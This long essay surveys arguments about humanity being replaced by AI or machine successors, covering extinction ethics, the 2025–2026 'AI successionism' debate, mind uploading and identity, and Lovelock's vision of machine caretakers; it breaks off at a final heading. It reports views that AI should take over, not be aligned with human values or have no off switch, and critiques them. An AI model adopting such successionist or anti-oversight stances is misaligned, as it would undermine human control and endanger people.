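The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think only the process can be bad, so they would see nothing bad in everyone freely deciding not to have children. People with a further-loss view think the condition can be bad as well, because it would mean no more happiness, art, science or moral choice. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think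 the condition would be better than continued human existence, although most of them condemn any violent way of reaching it.

The difference between terminal extinction and final extinction, which leaves no successors, also divides the people who want humanity to end. As Torres explains in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, philosophical pessimists and some radical environmentalists want a future with no creatures like humans, while others want humans to disappear because something they consider superior would take over. Together these distinctions give the following verdicts:

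| View | People freely stop having children and leave no successors | People freely stop having children and leave flourishing successors | Machines kill everyone and then flourish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Not bad | Very bad |
| Further loss | Very bad | Bad only if the successors lack something that mattered | Very bad, though much of the future's value may survive |
| Pro-extinctionist | An improvement | Depends on what the successors suffer or destroy | Very bad as a process, with the same doubts about the result |

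The equivalence view allows Shiller's gradual extinction but gives no reason to want it. His argument depends on something closer to the further-loss view, on which future happiness counts even if nobody would miss it. But that view can justify more than he wants. Some philosophers estimate that the reachable universe could support 10⁵⁸ digital people. If only total happiness mattered, the deaths of some eight billion people would barely affect the total, and it would be right to force replacement on them if they refused. Shiller prevents this by limiting how much living people may lose. That limit has to rest on something like rights rather than on total happiness, and people who take rights seriously may not accept the rest of the calculation.

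Free consent would also be very hard to obtain. Suppose 99 per cent of people agreed to have only artificial children, and the remaining 1 per cent kept having human ones. If that group grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach the size of today's population in about 460 years. Its members would mostly have grown up among people who rejected the plan. Voluntary extinction would therefore need almost everyone to agree in every generation, and anyone organising it would be constantly tempted to pressure those who refused.

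Even a peaceful end to humanity could be hard on the last generations. Torres argues that extinction causes suffering that other disasters don't, because people can no longer tell themselves that life will go on. The artificial offspring Danaher describes might relieve some of this suffering, but only for people who regarded them as heirs.

### Whose values would survive?

Danaher requires successors to share a broadly human set of values, though he leaves open how much they must share. Shiller relies on designers to choose their traits. Both arguments therefore require people to work out how to give an AI the intended values, and Shiller's depends heavily on his assumption that this will be comparatively easy. Erler notes that there is no particular reason a system built as a tool would have the qualities people want in an heir.

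It is also unclear who would choose the robots' traits. Lavazza and Vilaça would select socially helpful traits and leave out violent ones, and they suggest using an algorithm because people would disagree. But an algorithm needs a standard for a good choice, and the people who set that standard would face the same disagreement. Lavazza and Vilaça also doubt that anyone could build billions of such robots, and with fewer robots, someone would have to decide whose personalities to copy.

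Even if the first machines shared human values, later ones might not. The machines would presumably design their own successors, and Lavazza and Vilaça acknowledge that competition for scarce energy could make robots aggressive. Bostrom describes a similar drift in his outsourcing scenario, which begins with minds that value experience and ends with no such minds.

Some change in values would be acceptable. Most people today would not want the values of the twelfth century to have lasted forever, and later beings may see moral truths that people now miss. But new values are not better merely because cleverer beings hold them. Superintelligent machines might judge right and wrong better than humans if there are moral facts that any intelligent being can discover and will act on. Otherwise, they could pursue almost anything with great skill. Nobody has settled whether such facts exist. Even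 if AIs would literally be humanity's descendants, as Robin Hanson believes, they could have terrible values.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025 for his work in AI, compares AIs to children. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked how he would feel if AIs decided to wipe out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

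Many people who oppose replacement could agree with that remark, because they object to people dying and would object just as much if people had some other genetic material. The comparison with children has a similar weakness. Parents don't want an off switch for their children, but they would want somebody to stop a child from killing the family. Sutton also differs from Shiller in his dislike of control, since Shiller's case depends on designers being able to decide what their successors will be like.

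In *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, May 2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel reports on a private symposium about creating a "worthy successor". Daniel Faggella, who popularised the phrase, uses it for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. Samuel describes "AI successionists" as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. They think it is wrong to align AIs with human values because they expect AIs to become morally superior. This makes worthiness very hard to check, because people might struggle to tell whether a successor had rejected human values for good reasons or bad ones.

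According to Samuel, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. Their attendance shows interest rather than agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, spoke there in favour of keeping AI as a tool for human flourishing. On the Vox podcast The Gray Area, Samuel traced successionism to older religious ideas of salvation and transcendence.

The argument reached a much larger audience through Elon Musk. In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he wrote that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader" for something else. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes the post and several reactions.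 The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also understood him to mean that people were building a successor species.

Musk's sentence describes a success that wouldn't require humans to survive, a large change from his 2014 hope, but it doesn't call for human extinction. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) noted that he still had concerns about AI safety. In a podcast interview on 1 December, reported in Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), he said he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both develop. Taken together, his statements aren't a clear case for replacement.

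In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects to the term "successionism" because it covers only people who want newly built AIs to take over. Others want posthumans to develop from today's humans, for example by merging with machines, and Torres thinks this would end the species just as surely. Torres distinguishes the view that humans should disappear from the view that they could live alongside posthumans, but considers coexistence implausible because posthumans would find humans useless and want their resources.

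The warning about the term is useful, but the prediction is weaker because it depends on posthumans caring little about humans, and people who favour coexistence hope to create beings that do care. Torres also includes people who have never called for extinction. Torres writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would probably never publicly say that the human species should die out, but infers that extinction would be the likely result of what he wants. Even if that is right, someone can cause an outcome without favouring it.

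Much of the later debate was about handing over control, which would not require anyone to die. In November 2026 Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Amodei's response that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI systems. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He didn't want this, but he preferred it to everyone dying. The outcome he expected would be permanent disempowerment in Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, and accepting it is quite different from wanting humans to be replaced.

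*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for the appeal of succession. The risks of AI are painful to think about, especially for people who build it, and believing that replacement would be heroic or inevitable relieves the discomfort. This may explain why the idea spreads, but it doesn't determine whether Shiller's argument is sound, and fear of death could equally explain why people reject that argument.

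Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers on whether they would accept the replacement of humanity, so claims that the view is widespread rest on public statements and meeting attendance. There is a little more evidence about the public. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, which found that they don't regard Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as desirable. Torres claims that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by superintelligent AI. No poll supports a figure that high, but a plan for voluntary extinction would fail even if far fewer people opposed it.

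## Humans who become machines by degrees

People might also become machines themselves, by replacing worn-out organs and then parts of their brains with artificial ones, or by moving their minds into computers. If everyone did this, *Homo sapiens* would disappear even though nobody had set out to kill anyone. Whether anyone had died would depend on what counts as a person surviving.

### Moving a mind layer by layer

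Hans Moravec described the best-known version of this change in *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, retells it. A patient lies awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The surgeon then repeats four steps:

1. The hand maps the top few millimetres of tissue and records the signals that pass between its neurons.
2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer, runs it on a computer beside the bed and adjusts it until its signals almost match those of the tissue.
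3. The patient presses a button that lets the program's signals override the tissue's. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent.
4. The surgeon removes the layer, which no longer affects anything, and moves down to the next one.

Eventually the skull is empty and the whole mind runs on the computer. The surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in an artificial one. In Moravec's telling, the patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought.

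Harmless steps can add up to a fatal change, just as losing blood drop by drop can eventually kill a person. The story of gradual replacement is persuasive because no single step seems fatal. Losing a few cells and gaining a working substitute looks much like getting an artificial heart valve.

The button is also a weaker test than it seems. The program sends the rest of the brain the same signals that the tissue sent, including those that lead the patient to report no difference, so a patient whose experience was fading would give the same report. According to *Hans Moravec*, the philosopher David Chalmers published a similar argument seven years after Moravec. Chalmers finds such fading implausible because a rational person would have to be badly wrong about their own experience. His argument makes fading hard to believe but doesn't rule it out.

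### Copying, then dying

The surgeon could instead scan the whole brain at once, start a copy in a computer and let the original die. If the original lived for another week, there would be two people with the same memories, and the dying one might find little comfort in the copy's survival.

Moravec sees no great difference between the gradual method and the sudden one. He expects people to run several copies of themselves and to keep backups, which would restore everything except their latest experiences after a fatal accident. In the gradual method, his surgeon also copies each layer before destroying it. The main differences are that the mind never stops and there are never two complete minds at once. Anyone who thinks only the gradual method saves the patient has to explain why these differences matter so much.

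Existing technology is much closer to the sudden method than to the gradual one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that mapping the connections between neurons destroys the brain. Researchers do this after death, by preserving the tissue with chemicals and cutting it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick.

### Three views of survival

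Psychological theories of personal identity, which go back to John Locke, hold that a person survives as long as overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits connect the earlier person to the later one. Moravec's patient would survive on this view, and so would someone who died after a scan. Two surviving copies are a problem for the view, because each is connected to the original, but if both were the original they would be the same person, and they are clearly two people. Many philosophers therefore add that a later person is the original only if no one else has an equally good claim to be. But then whether the mind in the computer is the patient could depend on whether a nurse in another room has kept the original alive.

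Biological theories hold that each person is a human animal. The philosopher Eric Olson argues that this animal lasts as long as the processes that keep it alive. On this view, a person survives getting an artificial hip, but Moravec's patient dies when the body dies, even if the machine remembers the operation. Someone who replaced their organs one at a time would also cease to exist, though perhaps nobody could say exactly when.

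In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that people should care about psychological connections rather than identity. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a person's brain into a different body, so that two people wake with the original's memories and character. The original can't be both of them, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Yet if only one half had survived, the operation would have counted as a success, so the survival of both can hardly be as bad as death. In his view, psychological connections can hold in degrees and can have any cause.

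The table shows what each view implies if the computer is conscious.

| View | Gradual transfer | Copying, then death of the original | If everyone does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | The patient survives | The patient survives, unless there is a rival | Humanity survives, with its members still alive |
| Biological continuity | The patient dies with the body | The patient dies | Every human has died, and only successors remain |
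| Parfit | What matters survives | What matters survives | What matters in humanity survives, as far as the connections last |

If the biological view is right, universal uploading would kill everyone, even though people had believed it would let them live longer. Humanity might still survive in a looser sense. It survives the death of each generation because younger people carry on its languages, institutions and projects. Ord would probably count uploads as part of humanity if they could respond to moral reasons, even if none of them was the same person as anyone who had lived before.

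Moravec's own forecast is a problem for the psychological view. He expects uploads to think a thousand times faster than people, rewrite their own personalities and trade memories until they mostly remember other people's experiences. If a mind kept 99 per cent of its psychological connections in each year of its own experience, it would lose half of them after 69 such years, which would take about 25 days at that speed. On Parfit's view, the patient would survive the operation but keep very little of what matters after one calendar year.

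### Would anyone be in the computer?

Computational functionalism gives the most hopeful answer. It treats the mind as something like software, so any system that carries out the right computations is conscious. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes this as the dominant view of recent decades. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) develops a cautious version, in which consciousness depends on whether the machine has the right internal organisation. Neither a lack of living tissue nor the use of digital hardware settles the question, and the paper leaves open whether only biological materials can provide that organisation.

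The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the main rival, biological naturalism. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his 2025 paper as arguing that consciousness helps to regulate a fragile body that has to keep itself alive. A machine might predict events and reflect on itself without either ability helping it to stay alive. If Seth is right, Moravec's patient could lose consciousness at some point in the operation while the computer kept talking to the surgeon.

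An upload would be a harder case for Seth than a chatbot, because it would copy the brain's organisation as well as its behaviour. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that the causal powers biological naturalists care about might in principle exist in other materials. It also describes a proposal by Milinkovic and Aru that brains compute in a way conventional digital machines don't. Digital systems have separate levels, each hiding the details of the one below, while the levels in a brain depend on one another.

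The choice of replacement parts could therefore determine whether the patient stays conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that someone can accept computational functionalism and still deny that ordinary digital hardware could be conscious. If that view is right, artificial neurons that worked like living ones might keep the patient conscious, even though Moravec's bedside computer would not.

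People couldn't find out whether their uploaded friends were conscious by asking them, because a good copy would say that it felt fine whether or not it felt anything. Each such answer might persuade someone else to upload. If Seth were right, this could lead to the unconscious civilisation that Bostrom describes, whose members would have the names and memories of real people.

### Brain emulation in 2026

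Nobody can yet upload even an insect. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. A language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably invent a memory. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

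Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. The map of a female fruit fly's brain, finished in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest so far. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

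Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a brain has been uploaded. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats. *No we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model only issued commands such as "go forward" to a virtual body that already knew how to walk. A few simple rules could have replaced the brain model and produced much the same video. Two weeks later another team showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could also drive a virtual fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

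The main obstacle to emulating a human brain is a lack of knowledge rather than computing power. Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take 10 trillion instructions per second. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations per second, about 40,000 times Moravec's figure. Yet SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku that has fewer than ten million neurons. Moravec was estimating the power needed to do a brain's work, while the mouse model represents the biology of its cells. Nobody knows how much of that biology a faithful emulation would need, and data about living brains are scarce.

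*Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press, predicts that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades. Even that might not preserve a particular person, and a report its author co-wrote deliberately leaves out questions of consciousness and personality.

### Enhancing a whole civilisation

Bioethicists usually ask whether a person may take a drug or have an implant. Ćirković (2017), in *Enhancing a Person, Enhancing a Civilization*, argues that they have neglected what enhancement would do to a civilisation over many generations. He proposes a research programme combining bioethics, future studies and astrobiology to study how far enhancement can go, whether it leads towards a postbiological civilisation, and whether people should help shape that change.

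The proposal mostly raises questions, but it identifies a real gap. Each person who gets a memory implant may harm nobody, yet billions of such choices could end the human species without anyone choosing that result.

Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks this process has already begun, and in *The Merge* (2017) he points to phones that direct people's attention and algorithms nobody fully understands. He expects humans and machines to merge gradually, perhaps through electrodes in the brain or simply through close friendships with chatbots. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he thinks two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. Without a merge, he suggests, humans may turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, a phrase Musk had used in 2014.

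This argument rests on the assumptions that AI would want to dominate and that joining it would remove the conflict. Humans fight each other despite belonging to one species, so merging would bring peace only if the merged beings also shared aims. The word "merge" also covers very different events, from befriending a chatbot, which leaves a person's body unchanged, to uploading, which leaves no living body.

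According to The Nation (2026), Altman wrote on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them.

### People who refuse

In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026), Émile Torres argues that Altman's way of avoiding extinction, a full merge with machines, is itself a form of extinction, because digital people would belong to a different kind from *Homo sapiens*. Torres is right that the species would end, which Torres calls terminal extinction. Whether this would also be a catastrophe depends on the questions about identity and consciousness, since someone who survives the change and flourishes may not mind having left the species.

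The objection is stronger when it concerns people who remain biological. Torres thinks most people would not want to become software, partly because a tyrant could torture a digital mind forever. He also thinks the billionaires who controlled the technology would exclude most of the people who did want to. Truthdig overstates Altman's view when it says he believes AI and its digital allies would enslave everyone who refused to merge. In the 2016 interview it quotes, he predicted that without a merge either humans would enslave AI or AI would enslave humans, and he didn't discuss a world in which only some people merge.

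Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, favour using biological means to make people morally better, but only people who choose it. If people were equally free to refuse uploading, a small minority who refused could keep the species going, as with Shiller's plan, unless they were pressured to upload.

That pressure need not involve force. An upload that thought a thousand times faster could do about four years of office work in one working day, so few employers would hire anyone slower. Moravec presents uploading as a way to avoid being left behind while machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. People who uploaded because they could no longer earn a living would have consented, but without a reasonable alternative. A fair transition would have to guarantee an income, land and political rights to those who refused to upload,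 and prevent the faster minds from taking these away.

### Forests can't be uploaded

Even if every human survived becoming a machine, the transition could still be a catastrophe for the rest of life. Humans make up only about a ten-thousandth of the carbon in living things.

Moravec extends his plan to other species. He thinks the surgery would also work on elephants, whales and dolphins, although none of them could agree to it. For organisms with little or no nervous system, he would store information about their genes and physical make-up in data banks. For the simplest, this might be little more than their DNA sequence.

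But the argument that the patient survives doesn't apply to an oak, which has no memories or intentions for a computer to continue. An oak can survive only as a living organism, so biological continuity is the only one of the three views that fits it. By that standard, an oak that exists only in a data bank is dead, and its relationships with the fungi, insects and soil microbes of its forest have ended too.

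The fate of real forests would depend on how the uploads lived. They wouldn't need to eat, so the third or more of the world's land now farmed could return to the wild. But they might equally cover it with solar panels, and they would no longer need crops, clean water or breathable air themselves. Uploads that kept a human love of nature might protect it better than an indifferent machine economy would, but surviving as the same people wouldn't guarantee this, since humans already destroy forests they could have spared.

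## Machines that keep organic life alive

Machines might keep forests, animals and people alive because the machines needed them. James Lovelock, who co-developed the Gaia hypothesis, expected this. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would soon design and build themselves and replace humans as the most intelligent life on Earth. He called them cyborgs, though he meant machines with no living parts.

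### Why Lovelock expected peace

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Sun is getting brighter, so overheating is the greatest threat to life on Earth.
2. Electronic beings couldn't survive on a badly overheated Earth either.
3. Living things help to keep the Earth cool by taking carbon dioxide out of the air.
4. Electronic beings would therefore protect living things for their own sake.

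In *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from the book, Lovelock puts the highest average surface temperature that any kind of life could survive at 47 °C, compared with about 15 °C today. Above that, he expected a runaway greenhouse effect. He worried most about accidents, such as an asteroid impact or a huge eruption, that could kill so many organisms that the survivors no longer removed enough carbon dioxide. An Earth that was already warm would have little margin.

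Lovelock expected people to be useful too. In the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he said that plants are needed to capture sunlight and that humans contribute intelligence to the same system.

But Lovelock expected the alliance to be temporary, though of unknown length. In another extract from *Novacene*, published in Nautilus as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he wrote that the machines would need the organic world "initially at least", and that the new age would mark the end of nearly four billion years of biological life. In *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, Powell (2019) writes that the machines might replace plants with solar-powered equivalents, including trees that grow batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen would then run low and the sky would turn brown.

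### Do machines need a living planet?

Lovelock based the limit of 47 °C on his view of how oceans behave, not on what computer chips can tolerate, since chips routinely run hotter than that. The limit may be too low. In the climate model Haqq-Misra and Wolf used, the Earth still has oceans at an average temperature of 65 °C, although in other models they disappear at lower temperatures. Still, machines would have good reasons to prefer a cool planet.

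How much organisms cool the Earth is uncertain. Without plants and soil microbes to speed up the weathering of rock, more carbon dioxide would stay in the air. *Climate Cycling on Early Mars Caused by the Carbonate-Silicate Cycle* (2016) calculates that the Earth would end up about 7 °C warmer if land plants disappeared. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Organic Life Makes Earth Livable*, David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk estimated that a lifeless Earth would be about 15, 30 or 45 °C warmer if life speeds up weathering 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Schwartzman and Volk (2014) later estimated that the factor is roughly 100. That would raise the average temperature to about 45 °C, close to Lovelock's limit, while a 7 °C increase would raise it to a comfortable 22 °C.

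Even if the higher figure is right, machines could do this work. Jebari and Sandberg estimate that weathering removes about 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon a year, compared with about 7 billion tonnes released by human activity. Machines could therefore replace every root and soil microbe in this role by capturing carbon at about one thirty-fifth of the rate people release it. Rotting forests and soils would add to the task at first, but the slow carbon cycle would take hundreds of thousands of years to produce the full warming.

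Organisms will also eventually stop cooling the Earth, because there will be too little carbon dioxide left for them to remove. After that, only reducing sunlight would help. Lovelock himself thought the machines could put up mirrors. They would then need plants much less.

A defender of Lovelock could reply that forests repair themselves, and that sensible machines would not rely on mirrors alone. That is a good reason to keep forests as a backup, as long as the machines have no more valuable use for the land.

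The argument is much weaker for humans. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review in the London Review of Books, doubts that people are needed to control the climate and suggests that the cyborgs might keep people alive out of nostalgia. Lovelock expected the cyborgs to become millions of times more intelligent than people, so human intelligence would add almost nothing. He hoped they would enjoy people as visitors to Kew Gardens enjoy plants, but that would depend on the cyborgs' tastes.

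The machines could also leave. Lovelock thought nowhere else in the solar system would suit them better, and he dismissed Mars because making it fit for life would take a monumental effort. Machines that didn't need air or liquid water could skip most of that work. Their departure wouldn't harm the organisms they left behind. According to *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025), those organisms would probably have at least another billion years, even allowing for carbon dioxide reacting with rock on the sea floor. But nobody would be there to protect them when the Sun became too bright.

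### The caretaker argument

Organisms may need machines more than machines need organisms. Lovelock wrote that electronic life "alone can guide Gaia through the astronomical crises now imminent", in a passage that *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene* quotes. Jebari and Sandberg make a similar argument about human civilisation. They address it to ecocentrists, some of whom would welcome the collapse of modern industry because of the damage it does to nature:

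1. Ecosystems matter for their own sake, and the biosphere contains all of them.
2. If nobody intervenes, the brightening Sun will destroy the biosphere.
3. An advanced civilisation could delay this by at least a billion years.
4. Human industrial civilisation is currently the only thing that could do so.
5. Ecocentrists therefore have strong reasons to preserve it, even if they give human interests no weight at all.

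Jebari and Sandberg discuss changing the gases in the air and using the gravity of passing asteroids to move the Earth away from the Sun, but they describe a sunshade in most detail. The Sun will be 9.6 per cent brighter in a billion years, so a shade that blocked slightly less than a tenth of its light would be enough until then. The shade could grow by about one section a year, each 100 metres square. They say each section would weigh 15 kilograms, although their figure of 2 billion tonnes for a shade as wide as the Earth implies about 150 kilograms. Either would be a tiny amount to add each year.

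Repairing the shade would take far more material than enlarging it. After a billion years it would have about 1.2 billion sections. If each lasted a century, 12 million would need replacing every year, or nearly 2 million tonnes at the heavier weight. The world already produces more than 30 times that much aluminium a year.

Civilisation might destroy the biosphere long before it needs saving. Jebari and Sandberg consider this less likely than the biosphere's destruction without intervention, which they think is almost certain. They argue that destroying the biosphere, deliberately or by accident, would take much more effort than protecting it. They compare civilisation to chemotherapy for a slow but fatal cancer, which might kill the patient but would be rash to reject if it were the only drug that could help.

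They admit that they can't prove this, and that an ecocentrist might have reason to prefer collapse if civilisation were more likely to destroy the biosphere than to save it. Their evidence that the biosphere is tough comes from nuclear winter and climate change, and doesn't cover a machine economy that keeps expanding. An ecocentrist may also care about much more than whether the biosphere survives in some form. If a civilisation wiped out most species in the next few centuries and then shaded the Earth for a billion years, it would preserve only a poor remnant.

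Some ecocentrists might reply that the distant future matters less than the present. Jebari and Sandberg answer that when something happens is no more morally relevant than where it happens. This is reasonable, but it is still uncertain whether preserving today's civilisation will lead anyone to build a sunshade hundreds of millions of years from now.

### Would machines make good caretakers?

The argument is a reason to keep humanity alive only while nothing else could preserve the biosphere. Jebari and Sandberg accept that people might one day build technology that could preserve it without them, and they conclude that humanity must survive at least until then. Once that technology existed, an ecocentrist who gave human interests no weight might prefer the machines to people, since machines wouldn't need farmland.

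Unlike machines, humans need other organisms for food and breathable air, so they have a selfish reason to keep at least part of the biosphere working. That does little to protect rare orchids or deep-sea worms, but it would stop people from letting everything die. Machines could keep the planet cool with a sunshade and still let every organism on it starve. They would be reliable caretakers only if they valued living things and kept valuing them through repeated repairs and redesigns.

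Jebari and Sandberg warn against irreversibly handing control to pre-programmed robots and want people to monitor any such project for a long time. That advice would help catch early mistakes, but no human institution has lasted even 10,000 years. To have a 50% chance of avoiding a fatal failure for a billion years, any caretaker, human or machine, would need to keep the yearly risk below about one in 1.4 billion.

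### Life support for a planet

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026), published that July in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, sets out a much more ambitious plan. It identifies seven long-term threats and proposes a safeguard for each.

| Threat | Main safeguard |
|---|---|
| Brightening Sun | Block all sunlight and replace it with an artificial sun |
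| Sun's expansion into a red giant | Move the Earth 20 per cent further out |
| End of plate tectonics | Heat the Earth's interior with 8.2 tonnes of antimatter a year |
| Loss of water to space | Bring water from Jupiter |
| Changes in tilt and rotation | Move the artificial sun so that days and seasons stay the same |
| Collisions | Deflect asteroids and steady Mercury's orbit |
| Nearby explosions and passing stars | Shield the Earth with swarms of particles, and steer the Sun away from other stars |

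The artificial sun would get its energy from fusion reactors floating in the atmospheres of Jupiter and the other giant planets. Lasers would beam the energy to the Earth as light with the colours of natural sunlight. Harry estimates that the giant planets hold enough fuel for 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules. The Earth receives about 5.4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year, so the supply would last

4.9 × 10⁴⁰ / 5.4 × 10²⁴ ≈ 9.1 × 10¹⁵ years

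or about 9 million billion years, roughly two million times the Earth's present age.

The engineering is far beyond what people can do now. Replacing sunlight would take nearly 9,000 times the power humanity uses today. The shade would hang from a cable of carbyne, a form of carbon with the highest theoretical strength of any material Harry considers. Self-copying drones would mine the carbon from the asteroid Ceres, doubling their capacity every year. A beam of oxygen from Jupiter would fly past the Earth for 100 million years, and its gravity would pull the planet outwards. Harry gives the beam's flow as 120,000 tonnes a second, but the total mass given in the paper requires about ten times that.

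Harry also assumes that all this equipment can be maintained for as long as needed. A gap in Jebari and Sandberg's partial shade would let in somewhat too much sunlight, but if Harry's shade failed while the Sun was a red giant, the biosphere would die within hours. The plan includes a temporary shade, folded up on the Moon, that could cover the Earth for a month. For an even chance of lasting the full 9.1 million billion years, the yearly risk of a fatal failure would have to be below about one in 13 million billion.

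Harry argues usefully that known physics may allow a biosphere to outlive its star, but says much less about whether anyone would want to run the system. The biosphere would depend completely on its caretakers' goodwill. Harry allows for a civilisation that isn't human, and unmanned vehicles would do most of the work in any case.

### Valuing life itself

Mautner, in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), gives a reason to keep organisms alive that doesn't depend on their usefulness. His biotic ethics values the process all cells share, in which genes specify proteins and proteins help copy the genes. He distinguishes this from biocentric ethics, which values living organisms, species and ecosystems. A further version, panbiotic ethics, aims to spread gene and protein life as widely as possible, for example by sending microbes to young planetary systems.

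Biotic ethics permits extensive changes to life. Mautner accepts people with photosynthetic organs, mechanical parts or brains linked to computers, and he would allow new amino acids and new DNA bases as long as genes and proteins still reproduced each other. He objects to robots replacing humans, writing that "biological life would be eliminated if humans were replaced by robots". Taken literally, this is too strong, because bacteria and oaks could survive humanity's replacement. He objects because he thinks control should stay with "biological brains that have vested interest to perpetuate organic gene/protein life". He considers robots useful, so he could accept them working on a sunshade as long as beings with biological brains controlled it.

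A vested interest in life is a good safeguard against indifference, though people have often benefited from clearing forests. Mautner also argues that a danger to all life is an infinite risk, which no finite benefit can justify. This doesn't settle whether people or machines should be in control. If either might fail as caretakers, both choices involve some danger to all life, and it makes sense to compare how likely each is to fail.

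Mautner's case for valuing genes and proteins also has a gap. Organisms behave as if they were trying to survive and multiply, and he infers that this is their effective purpose, which people share because they are alive. But self-copying machines would behave the same way, so by this reasoning they would have the same purpose. Even if organisms have such a purpose, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to promote it. His appeal to people's sense of kinship with other organisms is stronger, because shared ancestry and genes support it, and a machine could understand that kinship without being part of it.

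A planet with nothing but bacteria would also satisfy biotic ethics, because it would keep the cycle of genes and proteins going. Holmes Rolston, by contrast, cares about particular forms of life. Jebari and Sandberg report that he thinks species and ecosystems have something like interests of their own, and that destroying a species is a "super killing" because it ends a whole pattern of life. They suggest that destroying the entire tree of life would be a "total killing". For most ecocentrists, they add, new life on other planets couldn't make up for this, because the duty is to protect existing ecosystems, not to produce as many as possible.

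People who value only conscious experience reject this starting point. In their view, nothing can be good or bad for a species itself, because a species feels nothing. Its last member matters no more than any other animal with the same capacity for pleasure and pain. They could still want machines to keep animals alive, because many animals probably have experiences and nobody knows whether machines do. Keeping animals would therefore reduce the risk of a planet where nothing feels anything.

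Wild-animal suffering complicates that reason. Disease, hunger, injury and predators cause a great deal of pain, and Jebari and Sandberg acknowledge that prolonging the biosphere would prolong it. Some fish lay millions of eggs, yet in a stable population only about two offspring per pair live long enough to breed. If the young can suffer, most lives may be short and bad. Biologists don't know which species can suffer or how early in life suffering begins, so nobody can say whether the total welfare of wild animals is positive or negative.

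Jebari and Sandberg point out that the objection, if fully accepted, would support ending animal life early. They mention two ways to avoid this conclusion. One is Rolston's argument that pain is useful in nature and that there could be less of value without it. The other is the view that people have a duty to help wild animals, which would be another reason for civilisation to continue. Rolston's reply explains why animals evolved to feel pain, but it does little to justify the suffering of an animal that starves in its first week.

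A duty to help would make a caretaker's job much harder. Some conservationists want to introduce predators because frightened grazers eat less and the vegetation recovers. A caretaker that prioritized ecosystems might bring in wolves, while one that prioritized individual animals might remove them and limit births with contraceptives. Both would keep organic life alive, but each would do it badly by the other's standards.

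### Genomes in an archive

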